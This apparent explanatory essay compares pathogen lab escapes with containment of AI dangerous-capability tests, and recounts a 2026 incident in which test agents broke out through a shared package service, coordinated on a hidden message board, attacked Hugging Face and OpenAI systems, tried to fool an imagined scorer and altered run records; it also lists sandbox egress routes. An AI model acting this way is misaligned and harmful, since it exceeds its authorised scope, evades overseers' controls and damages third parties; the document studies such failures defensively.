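# Lessons from laboratory escapes for containing dangerous-capability evaluations of AI models

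## What is being tested, and what would count as an escape?

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a test of whether an AI model can do something seriously harmful, such as break into computers or help someone make a weapon. Developers, the companies that build the models, run these tests on their own products, usually before release. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), non-profits such as METR, and private firms also run them as third-party evaluators. The results help determine whether a model is released, to whom, and with what protections.

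Testers try to isolate dangerous-capability evaluations from the rest of the world. In 2026 that isolation failed several times. In one case, agents that OpenAI was testing reached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Laboratories that handle pathogens have dealt with this kind of problem for much longer, since they also keep something dangerous to study it, and it sometimes gets out. Their documented leaks bear on how strictly testers should contain AI models, who should check the isolation, and what to require of the people who run the tests. The comparison has limits, mainly because a model, unlike a virus, can act at network speed and search for a way out.

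### Hacking, biology and autonomous action

Tests of hacking ability are often capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag, from a computer system. OpenAI (2026) described an AISI test from July 2026 in which models were told to act as cybersecurity experts, break into three connected simulated environments and bring back a final flag. AISI calls such a simulated network a cyber range. The model in such a test is an agent, meaning that it has a goal and tools, such as a command line, and works through many steps without a person directing each one.

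A test on biological weapons can look much more like an exam. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes sets of open-ended questions that test whether a model can give instructions, troubleshoot and coach someone in a dangerous field. Domain experts write the marking scheme, and a second model grades the answers against it. AISI also describes studies that compare people working with a model to people using ordinary tools such as internet search. The answers help to judge whether a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 uses two thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare expertise that novel weapons require. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model had reached CB-1 but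 not CB-2.

In an early test protocol, METR (2024) described the worry about autonomous action as a system that can carry out a substantial harmful task from beginning to end on its own. Evaluators don't want to test this directly, so they use stand-in tasks. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) used, among other tasks, a restricted version of a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. The task is harmless, but it matters because a model that can do AI research unaided might speed up the building of more capable models. Two months later, METR (2026) rated the next version, Mythos 5.2, a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, partly because of its result on the same task.

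### Why testers take the safeguards off

The public version of a model has two main kinds of safeguards. Safety training teaches the model to refuse certain requests, and classifiers are separate filters that monitor the exchange and block dangerous content. Testers often remove one or both. AISI switched off the developers' cyber classifiers for its July test, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) calls running without such safeguards standard for cybersecurity evaluations. Testers can go further by using a "helpful-only" model, a variant with little or no training to refuse. AISI asks developers for access to one, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports using one to measure how well that model could run a simulated covert influence campaign.

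A failed test is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that a success proves the model can do at least that much, while a failure may only mean that the testers did not find a way to elicit the ability. In its best example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the memory flaws of one common type on a benchmark. When other researchers built better software around the same model, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. If the choice of tools can hide that much ability, a trained refusal can presumably hide a good deal too, and a tester who leaves it in place mainly measures how often the model refuses.

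Testers have good grounds for measuring a model's full ability, even if the public never gets the unguarded version. Users sometimes find ways past safeguards, thieves may copy the model, and some customers get a version with fewer restrictions by design. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), for example, presents one underlying model under two names: Fable, with strong cyber and biology safeguards, for everyone, and Mythos, for organisations that apply for access. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, asks only that evaluators record whether safeguards were on or off and justify the choice.

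A model is often at its most dangerous while someone is testing it. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, attributes this to two causes that coincide. A newly trained model may have abilities that nobody has yet seen, so existing controls may be too weak for it, and the testers have deliberately relaxed some of those controls. AISI stressed after its July test that its settings did not reflect how the public uses these models. That is true, and it is also why the test's containment has to provide protection that safeguards provide elsewhere.

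### One test run, and where it can leak

Inspect, AISI's open-source testing software, shows how those walls are built in practice. Suppose a tester uses it for a small capture-the-flag exercise. The tester writes the task, which consists of a prompt telling the model to find the flag and a few files to put in place. Inspect then starts two containers, which are closed-off compartments on a single computer. The agent works from one and attacks the other, which holds the flag. Together they form the sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep the agent's actions away from other systems.

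The model runs elsewhere, usually on the developer's servers, where it receives text and sends text back. When its output includes a command to run, Inspect passes the command into the container from outside, collects the result and returns it to the model. This repeats until the agent gives an answer or runs out of time or budget. A short piece of code called a scorer checks the answer against the flag, and a log records the whole exchange.

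Each part of this arrangement has its own way out. Messages to the model leave the tester's premises by design and include the test questions, so AISI asks developers to guarantee that they will not log them. The tools provide another way out because some run outside the container. A command-line tool runs inside it, but a web-search tool does not, according to AISI's *Sandboxing*, the relevant part of the Inspect manual. Cutting the container's network therefore leaves the search tool online. Any custom tool that the tester writes also runs outside the container unless its code explicitly runs it inside.

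Egress is any route by which data or requests can leave a sandbox, and the most obvious one is the container's own network connection. By default, Inspect writes a configuration that gives the container no network access. If the tester supplies a configuration, it completely replaces the default one, and Docker, the container software, then allows outbound internet access unless the tester has included a line that disables it.

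The container runs on a computer called the host. If the tester shares a host folder that the agent can write to, a hostile agent could rewrite the configuration file so that later runs get more privileges than the tester intended. Inspect blocks such folders unless the tester overrides the block, though a container with special privileges can still give an agent access to the host. Passwords and access keys matter too, because an agent could use a forgotten key to a cloud account to escape even if every container is sound. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, a review from July 2026, treats memory, tools, credentials and the execution environment as part of the security boundary once a model is connected to them, and recommends testing that boundary along with the model's hacking ability.

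The scorer also runs outside the sandbox, and it reads what the agent wrote. In *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* (August 2025), AISI was already considering whether an agent might use its output to attack Inspect's own code. NAAIMES advises evaluators to keep full logs of inputs, outputs and the agent's interactions with its environment. This is sound science, but it means that any dangerous answers the model gave in a biology test remain on file after the run.

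Because any single boundary can fail, Lu proposes putting the sandbox inside a second, independently enforced one, with the monitoring equipment between the two. If an agent gets through the inner boundary, evaluators can then treat that as a finding of the test, and may even let the run continue while they watch. The outer boundary protects everyone else. Lu notes that once an agent has altered another organisation's system or sent information out, shutting down the test may not undo it.

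### Four things that can get out

When most people picture an escape, they think of an agent's actions, such as requests, attacks, messages and purchases that affect real systems or people. Sandboxes are designed to contain these actions. AISI grades sandboxes by how far they restrict the agent's tools, how well they protect the host computer, and how tightly they control the network.

The theft of model weights, the numbers that training produces, is a different kind of escape. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's filters, and the developer cannot switch that copy off. A sandbox around the agent's commands does little against an outside thief or a dishonest employee, because the weights are stored elsewhere. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists weight security and the sandboxing of evaluations as separate measures. Barnett and Thiergart add that theft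 matters more when testers rely on variants without safety training, because any argument that attackers cannot do what the testers did fails if attackers get the same model. One common precaution is never to give testers the weights. METR, for example, tested Mythos 5.1 through a remote connection that Anthropic opened for ten business days. The two kinds of escape would coincide if an agent copied its own weights to another machine. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from three US agencies, tells testers to pay particular attention to channels that would allow this.

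Dangerous text and test material can also escape. This includes an unguarded model's answers, the questions, the experts' marking schemes, and the studies of how an attack might unfold that testers use to choose their questions. A model that answers biology questions in writing needs no command line or network of its own, so a sandbox may have nothing to contain. Such a test mainly needs secrecy, meaning encrypted storage, short lists of readers and care over who keeps the logs. Leaked questions also spoil the test. NAAIMES warns that models trained on a benchmark's contents may score higher than they would on unseen material, and a later developer could then misjudge what its model can do.

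Finally, staff carry knowledge out in their heads. People who spend months getting dangerous help out of models learn which requests work and how to remove safeguards. AISI has divided its staff into groups with named lists, given access on a need-to-know basis, and used code names for developers and individual tests. These measures limit how much any one person learns, but staff who change jobs still keep what they learned.

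### Breakouts, open paths and out-of-scope use

In an AI test, an escape occurs when an agent's actions affect people or systems outside the intended boundary. This can happen in three ways, each illustrated below with a hypothetical example.

A breakout is an escape in which the agent defeats a working barrier. For example, an agent might find an unknown flaw in the container software, take over the host and connect to the internet from there. An open path is access that the testers did not know existed. For example, a tester might leave out the line that disables the network, and an agent that has been told it is offline might then log in to a real company's server. Out-of-scope use is harmful use of access that the testers granted on purpose. For example, a tester might allow internet access so that the agent can download software, and the agent might email a stranger to trick her into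 revealing a password.

Whether the last of these counts as an "escape" is open to dispute. After agents in AISI's July test took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, AISI insisted in its *Incident Report* (2026) that no model had escaped its sandbox, because it had intentionally permitted internet access. That is technically right. But according to OpenAI's account of the same test, AISI's intended boundary was the edge of the simulated network, and the agents' actions went past it. Whether a barrier was broken, missing or left open on purpose makes no difference to a stranger who receives malicious code, but it matters a great deal to the tester, because a stronger container would have stopped only the breakout. An open path calls for checking the isolation before the run, and out-of-scope use calls for granting less access and monitoring what the agent does with it.

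The US agencies use a different criterion. They define a "control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies or controls, whether or not anyone outside is affected. An agent that disables its own monitoring inside a sealed sandbox has therefore caused a control incident but not an escape. Conversely, if an agent attacks the target named in its prompt and hits a real company because the network was open by mistake, its effects have escaped, though it has arguably done nothing uninstructed. The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that stopped short of an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. A sandbox left open for a month without any agent noticing would probably qualify.

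### The same words in a laboratory

Laboratories sort their precautions into four biosafety levels. BSL-1 is for microbes that do not normally make healthy adults ill, and requires little more than an ordinary bench and good laboratory practice. BSL-2, for moderate hazards such as salmonella, adds restricted access and ventilated cabinets for work that might release droplets into the air. BSL-3 is for pathogens that can cause serious or fatal disease when inhaled, such as the tuberculosis bacterium. Air flows inward from the corridor, and staff open samples only inside cabinets or similar enclosures. At BSL-4, the level for Ebola virus, staff wear sealed suits with their own air supply or work through gloves built into closed cabinets.

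A laboratory-acquired infection is one that somebody catches through laboratory work, whether or not it spreads further. An escape requires the pathogen to reach people, animals or places outside the intended boundary. If a technician pricks her finger, falls ill and recovers in isolation without infecting anyone, she has had a laboratory-acquired infection but the pathogen has not escaped. If she infects her family before she is isolated, both terms apply. The closest equivalent to the first case in an AI test is an agent that gets out of its container but not past the outer boundary. A virus that leaves through a cracked drain and infects cattle in the next field has also escaped, but a register of staff infections would miss it because no worker was infected.

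## How often do laboratories leak, and why?

Laboratory staff come into contact with dangerous pathogens fairly often, but few fall ill, and outbreaks beyond the building are rarer still. Nobody can calculate a reliable rate, because nobody knows how many laboratories there are or how many hours people work in them. The available counts also measure different events. Academic reviews mostly count infections and escapes, while regulators mostly count exposures, events in which a pathogen may have entered someone's body, whether or not they became ill.

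### Infections and escapes in the published record

Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023), in *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, searched the medical literature and three specialist databases for reports in English, Chinese and German. They found 94 usable reports, which describe 309 people infected with 51 pathogens. Eight of those people died. A single type of salmonella caused 154 of the infections, and 109 of these came from one American outbreak among students in teaching laboratories and employees of clinical ones. Some children who lived with these students and employees also fell ill. Strictly speaking, the children's cases were escapes, but nobody had separated family members from staff, so the review counts them all as laboratory-acquired infections.

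The same review lists 16 escapes, but in four of them the pathogen never got past the laboratory's outer barrier, so only twelve count as escapes here. At least three of the twelve made people outside the laboratory ill. In 2004, SARS spread from a virology institute in Beijing and caused eleven cases, whereas similar accidents in Singapore and Taiwan the year before had caused one case each. A laboratory strain of polio was found in eight or ten people in India. The largest escape began in 2019 at a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, which had used expired disinfectant. It led to 10,528 cases of brucellosis (a bacterial disease that people usually catch from livestock), 34 times the number of laboratory-acquired infections in the whole review.

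*High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) covers a narrower set of pathogens but a wider set of events. It includes only pathogens that could serve as weapons or that need similar safeguards. Not all of its 71 events were escapes, because it also counts deliberate attacks, accidents in weapons programmes, exposures that infected nobody, and infected mice that went missing. In one event, a Soviet weapons plant at Sverdlovsk released anthrax in 1979 after a mix-up over a filter that workers had removed for cleaning. Manheim and Lewis report that more than 100 people died.

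Their search was not systematic, and they call the result a lower bound. An earlier review that relied on PubMed, the main index of medical papers, had found only three of the 71 events. Many of the others became known because a now-defunct group, the Sunshine Project, asked universities for their internal records from 2003 onwards. Only a fraction of those requests produced anything.

### What regulators count

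Regulators see more of the everyday accidents. The Federal Select Agent Program oversees American work with "select agents", which are pathogens and toxins listed in law because they could severely threaten people, animals or crops. Anyone who holds one must report a "release", which means that a worker was exposed or that a pathogen got outside the first barrier, such as a safety cabinet. Most releases are therefore not escapes from the laboratory. In 2024 the programme received 273 reports of releases, of which 231 involved an exposure. Employers gave medical checks or treatment to 945 people, but none of them fell ill and no pathogen spread.

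Of those 273 reports, 190 came from organisations not registered to hold select agents, such as hospital and diagnostic laboratories. In a typical case, a technician opens a patient's sample on an ordinary bench and learns only later what was in it.

Canada's system covers many more pathogens. By law, every facility licensed to handle moderate or greater hazards must report exposures. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) counted 71 confirmed exposures that year, affecting 132 people. One person had a confirmed infection and two had suspected ones. *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada* (Tran, Abalos and colleagues, 2026) found 1,058 people exposed from 2016 to 2024. Of these, 36 (3.4%) had a confirmed or suspected infection, or antibodies that pointed to one.

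Older American figures are of similar size. From 2004 to 2010 there were 639 reports of releases, eleven of which involved an infection, with no deaths and no onward spread, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (2013). The Federal Select Agent Program reports no deaths among workers in regulated laboratories since it began in 2003, and no illness among the public. This record leaves out work that the regulations don't cover. Malcolm Casadaban, a University of Chicago researcher who appears on Manheim and Lewis's list, died of plague in 2009 after working with a weakened strain that was exempt from the rules.

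These low percentages are reassuring about ordinary accidents, but they are a poor guide to total harm, because one leak like Lanzhou's outweighs many thousands of harmless exposures.

### Human error, and what the label covers

Human error nearly always ranks first in tallies of what causes laboratory accidents. Klotz (2019), in *Human error in high-biocontainment labs*, analysed two sets of American reports, mostly from BSL-3 laboratories. One set went to the Federal Select Agent Program between 2009 and 2015, and the other to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, between 2004 and 2017. His percentages appear below with those from other sources, though each source classified its accidents differently.

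| Source | Events | People or procedure | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blacksell and colleagues | 309 infections | 69.3% "procedural error" | No such category |
| Blacksell and colleagues | 16 escapes | 10 | 1 (5 have no stated cause) |
| Klotz, select-agent reports | 749 incidents | 79.3% | 20.7%, including protective clothing |
| Klotz, NIH reports | 128 incidents | 67.2% | Not given separately |
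| Tran and colleagues, Canada, 2024 | 71 exposures | 62% human factors, 38% written procedures | 33.8% (several causes allowed per exposure) |

Klotz had only yearly totals in seven categories for the select-agent reports. He treated five of the categories, including needle sticks, spills and animal bites, as almost entirely human error, so even a bite from a struggling animal counts as human error. To be cautious, he counted every failure of protective clothing as an equipment failure. The NIH reports are much better evidence, since many run to several dozen pages. About two-thirds of the human errors in them were slips of the hand, and a quarter were failures to follow a rule.

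Even when an incident is described in detail, its recorded cause can depend on who classifies it. Klotz's *Supplementary material* (2019) describes a flood in a high-containment building. Someone left a tap running, the waste water treatment system could not handle the volume, and the high-water alarm did not reach the right maintenance staff. Water came up through the floor drains. Klotz lists this under human error, but an engineer could reasonably call it an equipment failure, and a safety manager might blame the alarm procedure. Facilities using the Canadian form don't have to choose, because they can name several causes. In 2024 they named an average of 2.35 per exposure.

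Blacksell and colleagues attribute 69.3% of the cases in their review to procedural error, but that share falls to about 41% without the most common salmonella, for which they attribute 150 of 154 cases to such error. Their category is also broad, since it includes suspected breaches and inadequate training. Ross and Harper (2023), in *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches*, also blame avoidable human error for most accidents, and Chatham House's *The hidden scale of laboratory accidents* (2023) gives a figure of nearly 70% of known causes. But Harper also co-authored the Blacksell review, so this is probably the same evidence repeated.

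The "human error" label is least certain for accidents that made someone ill. Klotz's NIH reports include eleven infections. Investigators confirmed human error in three and never found the cause of the other eight. Klotz thinks error is likely in many of those eight, which is plausible but a guess. In Canada, 31% of the infected people had no known route of exposure, against 10% of those who stayed well. Those who stayed well were also more likely to have had preventive drugs within a week (30% against 11%). One explanation is that people get treatment after accidents they notice and fall ill from those they don't. If so, a register of noticed accidents is a poor guide to the accidents that cause illness.

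Janet Parker, the last person known to have caught smallpox, was a medical photographer who worked on the floor above a smallpox laboratory in Birmingham, England. She died in 1978, and how the virus reached her is still uncertain.

### The missing denominator

The escape rate is the number of escapes divided by the amount of work done, but there is little data on how much work laboratories do. Even the number of BSL-3 laboratories in the world is unknown, although there must be several thousand, since the United States alone had 1,362 in 2008. Hours of laboratory work would be a better measure, but data on them is even harder to find.

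Canada calculates its exposure rate per licence, which gives 67.5 exposures per 1,000 licences in 2024. But one licence may cover a small company and another a large hospital, and the Canadian system does not collect working hours or workforce size. This makes sectors hard to compare. According to Nafees, Gauthier and colleagues (2025), in *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2023*, private companies held half of all licences in 2023 and reported four of the 63 exposures. They may be far more careful than hospitals and universities, but they might equally handle fewer live cultures per licence or report a smaller share of their accidents.

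The American figures are easy to misread in a similar way. At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had approval to work with select agents. Dividing the year's 273 releases by that number would not give a meaningful rate, because most of them happened in unregistered laboratories, whose staff are not among the 8,902. The 83 reports from registered organisations amount to about nine per 1,000 approved people, but even this rate does not distinguish between someone who enters the laboratory twice a year and someone who works there daily.

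The count itself is too low as well. Manheim and Lewis point out that a worker who reports an accident may get the blame, the laboratory may lose funding, and the government behind it may be embarrassed. Legal duties help only up to a point. Canadian inspectors visiting one site found unreported exposures going back to 2016. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, looked for failures of inactivation, the treatment meant to kill a pathogen so that people can handle it under weaker precautions. The regulator knew of ten between 2003 and 2015, and the auditors found eleven more. (They also discussed the Army laboratory that posted live anthrax around the world for twelve years in the belief that it was dead.)

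Klotz argues that under-reporting should not change the share of incidents caused by human error, because it reduces the number of those incidents and the total by the same factor. That is true only if people report their own mistakes as readily as equipment failures. Given the incentives that Manheim and Lewis describe, they probably don't, so the true share is probably higher than his estimate.

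Reported releases of select agents have risen, and fuller reporting, especially by hospital laboratories, explains the rise better than growing danger does, although the totals alone cannot prove this. USDA and HHS's *Report to Congress on Thefts, Losses, or Releases of Select Agents* (2007) counts 83 reported thefts, losses or releases from February 2003 to the end of 2006. An official report obtained by the campaign group Judicial Watch lists 193 releases in 2018 alone, 138 of them from work done outside a safety cabinet or similar equipment. In 2024 there were 273. The number of people with approved access fell over part of this period, from 10,639 in 2010 to 8,902. Infections did not rise with the reports, as there were eleven in the seven years to 2010 and none in 2024.

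Searching more thoroughly raises the number of recorded infections, much as a legal duty to report them does. *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*, by Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, covered 2000 to 2024 and found 712 infections, more than twice the number in the Blacksell review, for a period only about three years longer. Differences in openness also distort comparisons between countries. The United States accounts for 238 of the 309 infections in the Blacksell review. It does a great deal of this research, but it also has laws that let outsiders request the records.

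### The influenza of 1977

For some outbreaks, even the involvement of a laboratory is disputed. In 1977, H1N1 influenza, which had disappeared from people twenty years earlier, came back and infected millions around the world. Influenza viruses mutate steadily as they pass from host to host, so the virus should have changed considerably if it had been circulating unnoticed. Instead, it was almost identical to strains from around 1950. The obvious inference is that it had spent those years in a freezer, and Manheim and Lewis consider it nearly certain that human action brought it back.

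They are much less sure how the virus got out. A laboratory that worked with old strains, perhaps for a weapons programme, could have infected a member of staff without knowing it. The virus could also have spread from volunteers in a trial of a live vaccine, which contains a virus weakened so that it causes little or no illness, if an old strain was still too strong. Manheim and Lewis also treat deliberate release as a reasonable theory, although their table lists the event as an accident. The genetic evidence cannot settle this, because a virus from the same freezer would look much the same whichever way it got out, and no record is available of who thawed it and why.

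Estimates of how often research starts a pandemic depend more on this case than on the rest of the data, because its classification determines whether laboratory accidents caused one influenza pandemic in the late twentieth century or none. The origin of COVID-19 is also unresolved.

### Can another field borrow these numbers?

These figures do not give a usable rate for AI tests, because a year of laboratory work has no clear equivalent in test runs, which a single evaluator can start by the thousand. The breakdown of causes does not carry over well either, since so many of the errors are needle sticks and spills. The finding that applies better to AI tests is that many exposures happen when staff do not know what they are handling, like the technician with the patient's sample. Testers make a similar mistake when they believe a sandbox's network is closed but a path out is still open.

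AI testers could also report escapes as a share of the tests they checked, whereas biosafety lacks the denominator for such a rate. Testing software such as Inspect already logs every run, so a developer could publish the number of runs it had checked alongside the number of escapes and near-misses it found. Without the number of runs checked, readers couldn't tell whether a handful of known escapes was a minute fraction of all tests or a large share of the few that anyone examined. As with the American and Canadian registers, the developer that searches its logs most thoroughly will probably report the most escapes.

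## How did OpenAI's test agents reach Hugging Face?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in sandboxes with no direct internet connection. Agents got out through a service that OpenAI had given them for installing software, and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI described the sequence of events in a technical report in August. On the same day, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, published a separate study of how the agents had behaved and why.

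### A sandbox with a shared service

The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. Each task names a flaw in a piece of software, and the agent must use that flaw to break in and retrieve a flag. OpenAI ran it without the classifiers that protect its products. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI had never planned to release this model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public already used with safeguards on.

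OpenAI gave each agent its own container, intending to keep the agents apart. But agents often need to install software packages, so OpenAI hosted Artifactory, a commercial product that downloads packages from the internet and stores copies. This was partly a safety measure, because the containers never had to contact public package sites themselves. However, many containers shared one Artifactory installation and one set of credentials (the passwords and keys that let a user in).

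Each container was offline, but the package service weakened the barriers between the agents and the internet and between one agent and another. The service could reach the internet, so an agent that gained control of its requests could reach the internet too. It also stored files where every agent could see them, so one agent could leave something for another to find.

### Early signs, and a restart on July 7

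The trouble began in training, which used the same kind of sandbox. On May 8, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using material behind Google Drive links that it could not open. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried and failed to make the package service fetch the material, but in the process it stored a file in the service. Four days later, another agent left a note there asking for a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and eventually they were using the service as a message board.

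The shared credentials already allowed the agents to write files, so they could build this board without hacking anything. This was an open path between sandboxes. On May 26, agents broke out by exploiting a flaw in the service to reach the internet. The same day, agents in an unrelated research run used OpenAI's controlled browsing service to write files to Hugging Face, with access keys that users of the site had accidentally made public. This was closer to out-of-scope use. OpenAI has found no evidence that this activity was connected to the July intrusion.

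In late May, one of OpenAI's teams noticed some of the forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the next incident, in July, did not know about the board or understand its significance.

That incident had started on June 26, when agents in an ExploitGym run used a previously unknown flaw to become administrators of the package service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but on-call staff advised that the run could continue. The agents' activity overloaded the service, which went down late on July 4. While restoring it on July 5, responders discovered that the agents had been controlling it. The responders took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and built a new copy. They also removed the shared credentials from new runs, blocked the route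 the agents had used, and told JFrog, which makes Artifactory, about the flaw. Tests resumed on July 7.

These were sensible repairs, but the package service was still connected to both the agents and the internet, so another flaw in it could undo the isolation again, and it turned out to have several. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) cites JFrog's release notes from later that month, which credit OpenAI with finding eight vulnerabilities.

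The rebuild also erased the message board as a side effect. But part of the research model's training had taken place while the board and the route to the internet were open, and the rebuild did not undo what the model had learned. When OpenAI later searched the records of one training run behind the model, it found that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings and shared data they were not supposed to share as the run went on. Some of this behaviour had earned rewards, which made it more likely to recur.

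### The new route out, and the intrusion

At 00:06 UTC on July 8, an agent reached a public bug-tracking page through the rebuilt service. Later that day, agents began leaving messages again, this time in folder names. To gather ideas, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible set up the board that most of them came to use. Three hours after the board's first message, 53 agents had posted there.

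By July 13, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR and Redwood's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The 1,200 were a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched that week.

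On July 9, an agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt, so the agent got around them and broke out through the package service.

Agents also needed somewhere to work from, so on the same day they took over a program that somebody outside OpenAI was running on Modal, a company that rents out computing power. On July 10, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board. Early on July 11, the same agent uploaded a malicious dataset that exposed internal files on Hugging Face's servers, including more credentials. By the afternoon, agents could run their own commands on those servers. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator-level access to several clusters (groups of machines managed together).

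Some agents coordinated the attack by assigning jobs to others. At about 01:30 on July 12, many agents stopped at once, including all eleven that the investigators identified as the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process killed them, but could not determine which one. The process was probably not a response to the attack, since nobody at OpenAI knew about the attack yet. The remaining agents carried on until Hugging Face shut them out on July 13.

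### Hugging Face noticed first

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, described an intrusion that autonomous agents carried out from start to finish. The company had detected it with a monitoring system that uses a language model to sort real threats from daily noise. Hugging Face could not yet tell which model was behind the attack or who was running it.

Hugging Face's own investigation was hindered by the kind of safeguards that OpenAI had switched off. The company first gave its attack logs to commercial models, but their filters could not distinguish a victim's analysis from an attacker's work, so they blocked the logs. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own machines. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions.

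On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Meanwhile, OpenAI's agents were attacking the company's own research network. An alert on July 19 flagged unusual activity involving the package service, and staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs that day. By then, the agents had administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

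While clearing up, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and on July 20 it asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because of the attack. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, this was when OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced its part in the attack on July 21. Hugging Face had cut off the attack six days before the alert that led OpenAI to discover it.

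### Impossible tasks and a scorer that did not exist

Some ExploitGym tasks cannot be solved as intended, because the named flaw gives no way to reach the flag. ExploitGym's creators estimate that this is true of 30 to 40% of the target programs, according to Wijk and colleagues. OpenAI reports that, before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been answered correctly by any of its models. Both figures could be right, since a model can sometimes get the flag for an impossible task by an unintended route, and some of the 198 may be solvable but very hard.

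Those 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An agent that can't finish its task, and has been trained not to give up, can use the rest of its budget to look for another way. The package service was one of the few things these agents could reach. OpenAI also found that agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to end up on the board.

The impossible tasks do not fully explain the attack, because the agents soon had a way to get the flags. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out from public material how ExploitGym generates its flags and could calculate the flag for any task. But they had also read the benchmark's paper, and inferred that a scorer would read the record of each run and reject any flag obtained without using the named flaw. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the agents could have submitted their calculated flags and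 received full marks.

The agents instead spent days trying to deceive this imagined scorer. Some tried to replace the target programs with easier ones. Others gave up their own chances of success by running risky experiments from which the rest might learn how scoring worked. They were drawn to Hugging Face mainly because it might hold records of earlier test runs, which could contain clues. Wijk and colleagues examined 100 agents that joined the attack around its busiest hour for recruitment and found that 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in task solutions or other agents' records.

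OpenAI (2026) first explained the attack in its July announcement, which described models that were "hyperfocused" on finding a solution and took test answers from Hugging Face's database. Wijk and colleagues later found that learning about the scorer was the main motive for about 60% of the 100 agents, and finding solutions or records was the main motive for about 30%. Their account fits better with the fact that the agents already had the flags, but the two motives overlap, and a model classified the agents' motives with little human checking.

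The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A few refused to take part. Another hesitated over running unauthorised code at Hugging Face, then went ahead when a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part in the attack. The models' training in what they should not do therefore led agents to object but rarely stopped them from joining.

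The evidence is firmer on what the agents did than on why. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 run records, many of them millions of words long. They could not read these themselves, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and they acknowledge that the model could have misled them. Agents had also altered some of the run records. These problems are less likely to affect the message counts than the classification of motives, because most of the counts come from the board itself.

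### The harm, and where it stopped

Agents ran code on 41 of the Hugging Face workers that process users' datasets. They copied four private code repositories, read some private data, and obtained credentials for the company's databases, cloud accounts and internal messaging. They also took a private file from a user's account and posted some private test data publicly. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and advise its users to replace theirs. It also reported the intrusion to the police.

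Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with the public models and datasets that its users download, and it verified that its published software was clean. Tampering with these could have done much more damage by spreading the harm to people who had no part in the test. One agent did alter a private code repository and propose a change to it, but the change never reached a released product.

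OpenAI counted four user accounts, each on a different outside service, that agents also entered with exposed credentials during the incident. The agents used one account to relay traffic and another for storage, and only read from the other two. On Modal, they took over one customer's program and stayed inside that customer's container, so they did not breach Modal's own platform.

At OpenAI, agents read 956 secrets, such as stored keys, from a research system. They also made changes that may have exposed part of the company's internal network to the internet. OpenAI reports that this did not affect its customers' data or its products. It withdrew the research model, paused some training and has since redesigned how it isolates its research systems.

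Some details of the story changed over the summer. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* lists corrections that Hugging Face made, including one on July 30 that cleared ExploitGym's maintainers of any part in the incident. An unknown third party had put the program on Modal, though the program carried the name of a related benchmark, CyberGym. OpenAI said that Astra, the model it was preparing to release, was not involved. Its technical report adds that a different model from the same family took part in the July 19 attack on OpenAI's own systems.

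### What the usual safeguards would have changed
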